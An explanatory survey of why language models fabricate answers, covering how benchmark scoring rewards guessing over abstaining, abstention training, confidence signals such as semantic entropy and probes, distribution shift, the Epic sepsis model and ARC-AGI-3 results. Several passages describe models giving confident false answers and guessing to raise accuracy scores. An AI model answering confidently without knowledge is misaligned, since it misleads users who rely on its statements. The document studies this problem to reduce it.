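An error penalty changes this. Suppose a model has an answer that is 30% likely to be right. With no penalty, its expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30, which beats the zero for abstaining. If each error costs 1 point, it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40, and the model should abstain. In general, with a chance p of being right and a penalty L, answering pays when

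p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L/(1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

Such penalties are rare in the tests that developers advertise. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users, and its instructions could still lead the model to score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

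Scoring only by accuracy can greatly affect how models rank. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often.

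None of this proves that scoring changes what a model learns. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, provide better evidence, because they trained the same model under two scoring rules. Their method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one answer is an abstention and another is wrong, a rule that scores both −1 gives the model no reason to prefer either. A rule that scores the abstention 0 favours abstaining. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged over four sets of questions without access to documents:

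| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Abstentions scored like errors | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Abstentions scored 0, errors −1 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

When abstentions were scored the same as errors, the model stopped abstaining, which made it slightly more accurate but also wrong more often. Scoring abstentions separately from errors cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

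### Open rubrics and the SimpleQA experiment

If tests are to penalise errors, someone has to choose the penalty, and the right one differs between a pub quiz and a question about a lift's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which each question's prompt includes the scoring for errors and abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold is the same if errors score 0 and abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. If neither errors nor abstentions change the score, the model should always make its best guess, as in an ordinary accuracy test, but with the rule made explicit.

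Their experiment asked whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces fabrication. The method was simple. A model answered each question twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The researchers ran it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. Each cell gives the average score without and then with the method:

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 0, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
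|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But a score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so GPT-5's wrong answers must have fallen from about 44% to 14%. The score under the open rubric with a penalty of 1 reflects that improvement, rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

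Most of the reversal comes from the penalty and would occur even if nobody told the model about it, as the second column of scores shows. Stating the rule also raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the consistency check is not used. The small gains at a penalty of zero were obtained with a different method. The prompt forbade abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

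### Whether fabrication is inevitable

A theorem that calibrated models must fabricate does not imply that all models must. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, gives a trivial counterexample. A program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator would never fabricate if it answered only what they cover and said "I don't know" to everything else. In a 2025 talk of the same title, Vempala, one of the paper's authors, adds that post-training could in principle reduce the fabrication rate to zero.

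In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, only continues text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer, so changing the incentives cannot remove fabrication. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and models do produce it. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection and respond that learned abstention is just another pattern of text, unconnected to whether the model knows the answer.

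The *TruthRL* figures count against that stronger claim. Llama was right on 38% of the questions it attempted before the extra training, and on 60% after training with a separate score for abstentions. Abstaining at random would have left the share at 38%, so the abstentions must have fallen mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. But a fifth of all its responses were still false, so the signal it used to decide when to abstain was far from perfect.

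Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from testing an external checker, which compares each claim with a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. The checker prevented all false answers in their tests. This is a good case for using checkers where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't show that training cannot help.

A narrower objection is that the theorem concerns base models (models straight after pretraining), while the public uses post-trained ones. This is correct, as the preprint says. Post-training can damage calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, and a large miscalibration term δ makes the bound uninformative. The singleton rate therefore sets no minimum error rate for the chatbots people use. It explains how the tendency to fabricate arises, but explaining why it persists requires the argument about scoring.

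### Whether models follow a stated penalty

People seldom tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use. They argue for open rubrics, which state the rule, because these keep leaderboards from penalizing caution. A developer could also put a default confidence threshold in the system message, the instructions a model receives before the user's first question. Both uses work only if the model can follow a threshold.

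Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether twelve versions of small open models would abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The rate was already too high to rise much, but without the line it fell by 5.5 points, even though a higher threshold should lead to more abstention. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain, rather than applying the threshold.

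Larger models do better. The four in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, though not nearly enough. Prompt wording affects larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt written for GPT-4o and abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Some paraphrases of the prompt worked far better.

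Training on stated thresholds might help. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 50% and 90%, but it then answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, when it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, this version went back to answering 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

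### How much incentives explain

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) ranks the causes differently, arguing that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some fabrication and that scoring amplifies it. This is compatible with the *Nature* paper, which also begins its explanation with pretraining, but it suggests that better scoring could achieve less. *Fundamental Limits* also points out that human raters in post-training often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, an incentive that new benchmarks would not change.

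Rewarding abstention also has problems. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small model trained on medical multiple-choice questions went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3. On open-ended questions, the reward alone did not reduce fabrication because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

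*KARL* (2026) describes how training can cause the opposite failure, an "abstention trap". Early in training, most of a model's sampled answers to a hard question are either wrong or abstentions, so nearly every comparison favours abstaining. Once all the samples are abstentions, they all score the same and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains such collapses mathematically and proposes a fix.

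The claim that leaderboards cause fabrication to persist is the least tested step in the argument. Wei and colleagues changed the reward during training and saw the behaviour change, which supports the mechanism. But nobody has changed the industry's main benchmarks and observed what developers then release. OpenAI says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations. Companies can also act against those incentives. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor.

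## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

Rewarding a model for abstaining helps only if some signal distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Without such a signal, abstaining removes the same fraction of right answers as of wrong ones. Whether the model contains any signal of its own ignorance is a separate question from whether that signal affects what it does.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

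The signal that is easiest to compute is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Multiplying the token probabilities would penalise long answers, so researchers usually take the geometric mean. For three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%, the product is 0.36, and the score is its cube root, 0.71. This score combines uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording, and it requires token probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

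Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a number. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve models to give a confidence with each answer. The expected calibration error ranged from 49 to 84 percentage points on SimpleQA, but only from 3 to 14 on multiple-choice medical questions. Another method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the logits for "True" and "False". If the logits are 2 and 0, the softmax gives a confidence of 88%.

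It isn't clear which of these signals is best. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than word probabilities in instruction-tuned models. But Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found the opposite for Llama 3 8B on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. The calibration error was 53 points for stated confidence and 44 for word probabilities. Stated confidence was still slightly better at picking out errors. Among the 45% of answers each method rated highest, 57% were wrong for stated confidence and 61% for word probabilities.

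### Agreement among repeated answers

A model asked when a lighthouse was built, with no information about it, may give 1874 on one attempt and 1869 on the next. Consistency checks look for this variation by sampling several responses to the same question. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often each word of an answer, or a close synonym, occurs across the samples, and gives rare words a poor score. "1874" would score poorly if it appeared in the answer but in almost none of the samples.

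Counting words can mistake a change of phrasing for a change of fact. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping the samples by meaning. A second language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they go in the same group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

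H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. The full method adds up the probabilities of the sampled sentences in each group. A simpler version just counts the sentences and performed about as well.

Suppose ten answers about the lighthouse fall into groups of 7 (1874), 2 (1869) and 1 (1881). Then

H = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

If all ten answers say 1874, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0 bits even if the wording varies. An entropy computed over ten different and equally likely sentences would be 3.32 bits whether or not the answers agreed.

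Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six chat or instruction-tuned models. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while P(True) and the entropy of the exact wording each averaged about 0.70. Grouping answers by meaning can raise false alarms. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as different meanings.

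### When every answer repeats the same error

Now suppose the model has learned the popular myth that people use 10% of their brain. When it is asked how much they use, all ten sampled answers are 10%, so the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a correct answer, and no threshold can separate the two. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases and claim only to detect arbitrary errors, meaning those that change from one sample to the next. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out more generally that agreement among samples is not independent evidence, since they may all repeat one memorised error.

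Fabrications can be as stable as misconceptions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took the wrong answers to which post-trained models gave a probability of at least 95% and sampled each question ten more times. In 68% of cases, the model kept giving the same false name. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones.

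That is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues measured, since their models had also been post-trained. Differences in sampling probably explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues used a lower temperature, which makes samples more alike by favouring the most likely words, and they describe sampling on errors that the model had already made with high confidence. Semantic entropy seems to work for typical errors but to fail on highly confident ones, which users would most want to catch.

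### Classifiers trained on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, and predicts whether the answer will be right. Its training examples need answers that are known to be right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the last layer and got an average AUROC of 0.69, which fell when the training questions came from a different dataset from the test questions.

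Later probes do better, at least on a different task. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models on a mix of answerable questions and questions that nobody could answer from the information available. Some of the unanswerable questions concerned unsolved problems, and others came with a passage that lacked the answer. A probe called HaMI averaged an AUROC of 0.84 at telling the two kinds apart, while semantic entropy averaged 0.53. One possible reason is that a model's ten answers also agree when it declines every time.

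These results show that the models contain information about unanswerable questions. They don't show whether a model has an internal sign that it lacks a particular fact, such as a lighthouse's date, because a question about an unsolved problem may be recognisable by its type alone. For confident errors about obscure facts, the evidence is less encouraging. Huang and colleagues read out the intermediate layers of Mistral 7B as if each were the last, and found no early difference between confident right answers and confident wrong ones. In both cases, the first word of the answer became fixed only in about the last 15% of layers. When the answer was wrong, the correct word usually ranked far from the top, so the model was not suppressing a correct answer.

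### Whether later training damages calibration

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that calibration worsened after post-training, although *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that the report did not analyse how the scores had shifted. More recently, Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the share of wrong answers among those with a probability of at least 95%. For a calibrated model, this share should be no more than 5%.

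| Model | Calibration error, in points | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10 → 38 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 → 40 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 → 26 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2 → 26 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 → 37 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

The number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold. This slightly overstates the problem, because confident correct answers also became more common, but the last column shows that high confidence became less reliable. The chat format explains part of the increase, but three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions when given the same bare prompts. The counts for the same base model differ between the paper's experiments (97 and 63 for Mistral 7B), so the direction of the change is more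 certain than the exact ratios.

Huang and colleagues blame the training objective. Direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method, trains the model on pairs of answers, one of which is preferred. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and m is a scaled measure of how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. The push to increase m is proportional to σ(−m), which is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4. This push never reaches zero, so training keeps raising confidence even where the model has no knowledge to support it.

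The proposed remedy caps m. The model made 1,615 confident errors before the extra training and 1,630 after one ordinary pass over the data. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with the ordinary method and 1,559 with the cap. The mechanism is real, but most of this model's confident errors were there before the extra training began.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports the broader pattern by testing calibration on the meanings of answers instead of their words. If 70% of a base model's samples give the same answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time, even for models with under a billion parameters. Post-training or letting the model reason first can break this calibration. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

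The damage to calibration depends on the kind of post-training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewarding only correctness made small models more overconfident than any other scheme it compared. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning had a calibration error of 3.4 points after further training on examples of correct answers, but 13.5 points after more reinforcement learning instead.

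### Why a model answers anyway

Nguyen and colleagues examined the moment before a model writes its first word. They listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and defined a margin:

Δ = (highest logit of any other token) − (highest logit of an abstention token)

A positive margin Δ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for about 27% of the unanswerable ones. So the models often answered unanswerable questions despite having information that helped distinguish them from answerable ones.

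To find out why, the researchers used the fact that each part of the network contributes separately to Δ. They gave each candidate part an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (on), and trained the settings to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this twice, once with pressure to turn every part on and once with pressure to turn them all off. The parts whose settings resisted the pressure, a median of 5% of the network, form what the paper calls the commit-abstain circuit. Parts that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

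In one case, Llama 3B had to say whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis, which the benchmark labels an open research question. The margin was +7.9, and a single part of the network contributed +8.3 of it. The model answered yes. (Some readers would accept that answer, which illustrates how debatable such labels can be.)

Interventions support the account only in part. Switching off the abstention parts changed 17% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and 8% from answering to abstaining, as the account predicts. But switching off the parts that supposedly favour answering also made the models answer more, changing 32% of decisions to an answer and only 3% to an abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts encode much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, which would make "commitment-promoting"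 too simple a name for them.

A small classifier that uses the circuit's separate contributions is better than the model at deciding when to answer. Per 1,000 answerable questions, it wrongly declined 127, compared with the model's 320. Per 1,000 unanswerable questions, the reported accuracy implies about 245 unsupported answers, down from 296. The study did not check whether the extra answers to answerable questions were correct. Amplifying the abstention parts of the circuit up to threefold was much less efficient, preventing 99 unsupported answers per 1,000 unanswerable questions but causing 95 more refusals per 1,000 answerable ones.

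### How many correct answers abstention costs

Any model can avoid errors by refusing every question, so the useful measure is the number of correct answers lost for each error avoided. The worse an error is, the more correct answers it is worth losing to avoid it. Wu and colleagues include this tradeoff in their score, using the same kind of penalty as an open rubric. For a user with a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At 75% that is 3 points, so it is worth losing up to three correct answers to prevent one error.

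Users differ in how confident they need a model to be, so the score averages over all confidence thresholds from 0 to 1. A model that states confidence s then scores s if it is right and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong. Always abstaining scores zero. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that a model gets its highest expected score by stating its actual probability of being right. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time averages 0.48 if it always states 80% confidence, but 0.07 if it always states 99%.

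All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so users who relied on the models' stated confidence would have done better with no answers. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from −2.97 to −0.25. Recalibrating its confidence on held-out questions cut its calibration error from 68 points to 1.5, but the score rose only to 0.02. The corrected confidence values were accurate but mostly too low to justify an answer. The scoring method itself removes no answers, so it discards no correct ones.

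Zong and colleagues tried to change the model's decision to answer or abstain using only a prompt. In it, they asked the model for its confidence, set payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has the higher expected payoff when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p must be above 70%. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see how much payoff it had given up by not answering.

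GPT-5 mini abstained on 436 of every 1,000 PopQA questions. When forced to guess on these, it got about 86 right and 350 wrong, so abstaining lost one correct answer for about every four errors it avoided. The model still answered too often, since only 64% of the answers it chose to give were right. Accepting only answers whose stated confidence passed a fixed cut-off did slightly better at the same number of answers. Without the principles, raising the announced penalty from 1 to 100 points hardly changed the share of its answers that were wrong (42% and 43%), although at 100 points it should have answered almost nothing. A simpler prompt that told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had erratic effects. Under that prompt, Llama 3 8B answered only 2 questions in 1,000.

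Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two kinds of training on Qwen3 14B. One used reinforcement learning to reward the model for abstaining when its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. The other left the model unchanged and used 8,000 examples to train a separate copy, the selector, to judge whether an answer was correct. They tested both on trivia questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

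The selector released 31% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. The model's own P(True) score, after recalibration, released 20%, of which 23% were wrong. So the selector released about the same number of errors and two thirds more correct answers. No variant of reinforcement learning was consistently better than another across three training runs. The automatic grading was too strict. A human review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones marked as errors, but correcting them barely changed the selector's advantage.

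The table puts these results on one scale, calculated from the published figures. The last column shows how many right answers abstaining at random would have lost for each wrong answer it avoided, which is the ratio of right to wrong answers at the start.

| Method | Starting point | Correct answers lost per error avoided | If abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated payoffs, GPT-5 mini | A guess at every question | 0.25 | 0.8 |
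| Stated payoffs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | A guess at every question | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Stated payoffs, Llama 3 8B | A guess at every question | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3 14B | Same model with thresholds in the prompt | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Recalibrated P(True), Qwen3 14B | Uncalibrated P(True) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Learned selector, Qwen3 14B | Uncalibrated P(True) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| TruthRL training, Llama 3.1 8B | Released model | 0.03 | 0.6 |

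Every method beat random abstention, so each used some information about what the model did not know. The number of correct answers lost per error avoided does not rank the methods, because the questions and models differ, and a model that is mostly wrong loses few correct answers by abstaining. TruthRL's very low figure also includes any improvement in the answers themselves. Even the selector's loss of 0.9 correct answers per error avoided is well worth accepting at a threshold of 65%, where one error counts as much as 1.9 correct answers.

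The selector's advantage did not fully carry over to new questions. On a set drawn from real Google searches, it released 9.5% of answers, and 43% of those were wrong. It still scored better on average than the recalibrated P(True) filter, but worse than a system that answered "I don't know" every time.

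## How accuracy falls when the world differs from the training data

The selector that Terven and colleagues trained did worse on Google searches than on trivia. The selector had not changed, so the difference came from the questions and answers it had to judge. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

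Let x be the features a model receives and y the outcome it predicts. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Write P for the distribution in training and Q for the one in use. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input still means the same thing:

P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

Suppose a car's camera software is right about 95% of daytime scenes and 60% of night scenes. If 90% of the test scenes are from daytime, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. For an owner who does half their driving at night, accuracy falls to 77.5%. A developer who knows the new mix can calculate this beforehand by weighting each test scene by Q(x)/P(x), its probability in the new mix divided by its probability in the test data. For a night scene, the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5. This method fails if the test data comes from San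 Francisco and the car is driven in a Boston winter, because there are no snowy scenes to weight.

In label shift, the outcomes become more or less common but look the same when they occur:

P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x | y) = Q(x | y)

During a flu outbreak more patients have flu, but flu still causes the same symptoms.

In concept shift, the same input comes to mean something different:

P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x)

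If a model flags incomes high enough to be taxed and the government raises the threshold, the model will be wrong about everyone whose income falls between the old and new thresholds. The incomes have not changed, so a developer who monitors only the inputs will not notice the errors.

These categories overlap, and real shifts often combine them. Label shift also changes P(y | x), by Bayes' rule, so researchers often reserve the term "concept shift" for changes in P(y | x) that a new base rate cannot explain.

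### How a change in prevalence changes what a positive test means

Label shift can do harm even when accuracy stays the same. Take a test with 90% sensitivity (it detects 90% of ill people) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of healthy people). A clinic where 20% of patients are ill adopts it, and then a clinic where 2% are ill does too. Per 1,000 patients:

| Share ill | Ill patients who test positive | Healthy patients who test positive | Chance that a positive is ill |
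|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 180/260 = 69% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 18/116 = 16% |

In both clinics, 90% of results are correct. But software trained on the first clinic's data would report that a patient who tests positive is 69% likely to be ill, which would overstate the risk in the second clinic more than fourfold.

This error is easy to correct if the new prevalence is known. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the first clinic the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%, and in the second from 1:49 to 9:49, or 16%. A clinic can estimate its prevalence π without diagnosing anyone, from the share of tests that come back positive. In the second clinic that share is 11.6%, and solving 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.116 gives π = 2%.

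All of this assumes that ill patients look the same at both clinics. If the second clinic sees people earlier in the illness, when the test detects only 60% of cases, 11% of tests come back positive and the same equation gives a prevalence of 1.25%. The clinic would underestimate how common the illness is, and it could not notice the mistake from the test results alone.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

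Covariate shift reduces accuracy mainly because models often learn shortcuts, cues that predict the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere, instead of the features that determine the outcome. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a small mark on the image. Half of all patients have pneumonia. The mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases, while the visible signs in the lungs match it in 85%, so a model trained for accuracy tends to rely on the mark. At a hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone, a model that relied on the mark alone would diagnose pneumonia in every patient and be right half the time. Testing the model on held-out images from the first hospital would not reveal this problem, because the mark still predicts the diagnosis there.

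Tests of current models can contain shortcuts too. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports on a Stanford study that gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the questions from six image benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and on medical benchmarks up to 99%. Part of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, since several of the benchmarks are multiple choice. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan, though the result doesn't prove that the models ignore images when they have them.

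A related problem arises when two cues predict the outcome equally well in the training data. In a town where every room measures 20 square metres and homes cost €3,000 per square metre, a model could learn to multiply the floor area by €3,000, to multiply the number of rooms by €60,000, or to average the two results. All three rules give the correct price in that town. In another town, a home of 100 square metres has four rooms instead of five, and the rules predict €300,000, €240,000 and €270,000.

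D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The researchers found that such models could behave quite differently under new conditions, even when they differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They showed this in fields including image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. A developer who picks one of these models by its test score is in effect choosing at random among rules for the second town. To tell the rules apart, the developer needs homes where area and room count diverge, and more homes from the first town would not help.

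### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case of a deployed model performing worse than expected in new settings comes from American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

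In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, covering 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it with an AUROC of 0.63, where random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

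The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects a change in the definition of sepsis (y) as well as in the patients (x). The researchers defined sepsis by clinical criteria, whereas Epic had relied on billing codes. One researcher told the University of Michigan, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this feature may have worked as a shortcut, raising the score for cases that staff had already noticed.

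Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold to the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases:

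| Site | Patients with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | AUROC | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site. On the same encounters, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Even so, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

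The differences between sites go beyond label shift. Michigan has the smallest share of correct alerts because far more of its patients without sepsis trigger one. If only prevalence varied, MetroHealth would have the smallest share, since sepsis is rarest there. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's share would have been about 6% instead of 20%. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those they catch in hospital, which are harder to predict. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. A hospital like Michigan's that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

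These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. As Epic recommends, the study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, and these made up 10% to 30% of cases. The alerts may also have influenced when doctors ordered the tests and drugs that define a case, though sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's other models also did worse, and varied more, in outside studies than in Epic's own.

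### Expired facts and unfamiliar games

Language models face the same kinds of shift. A model's training text ends on some date, and when the right answer to a question changes after that, the change is concept shift. A model whose training text ended in mid-July 2026 might correctly have learned that the record on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 was about 8%. By the end of that month the record was 30%, and by November it was 100%. The model can find the newer figure through web search if it searches instead of answering from memory.

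ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure how models handle novelty. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline, and people can solve all of the games. The scoring, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people needed, so a model that solves a game by trying everything gets a low score.

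At the launch in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the last row, from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | under 1% | – |
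| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

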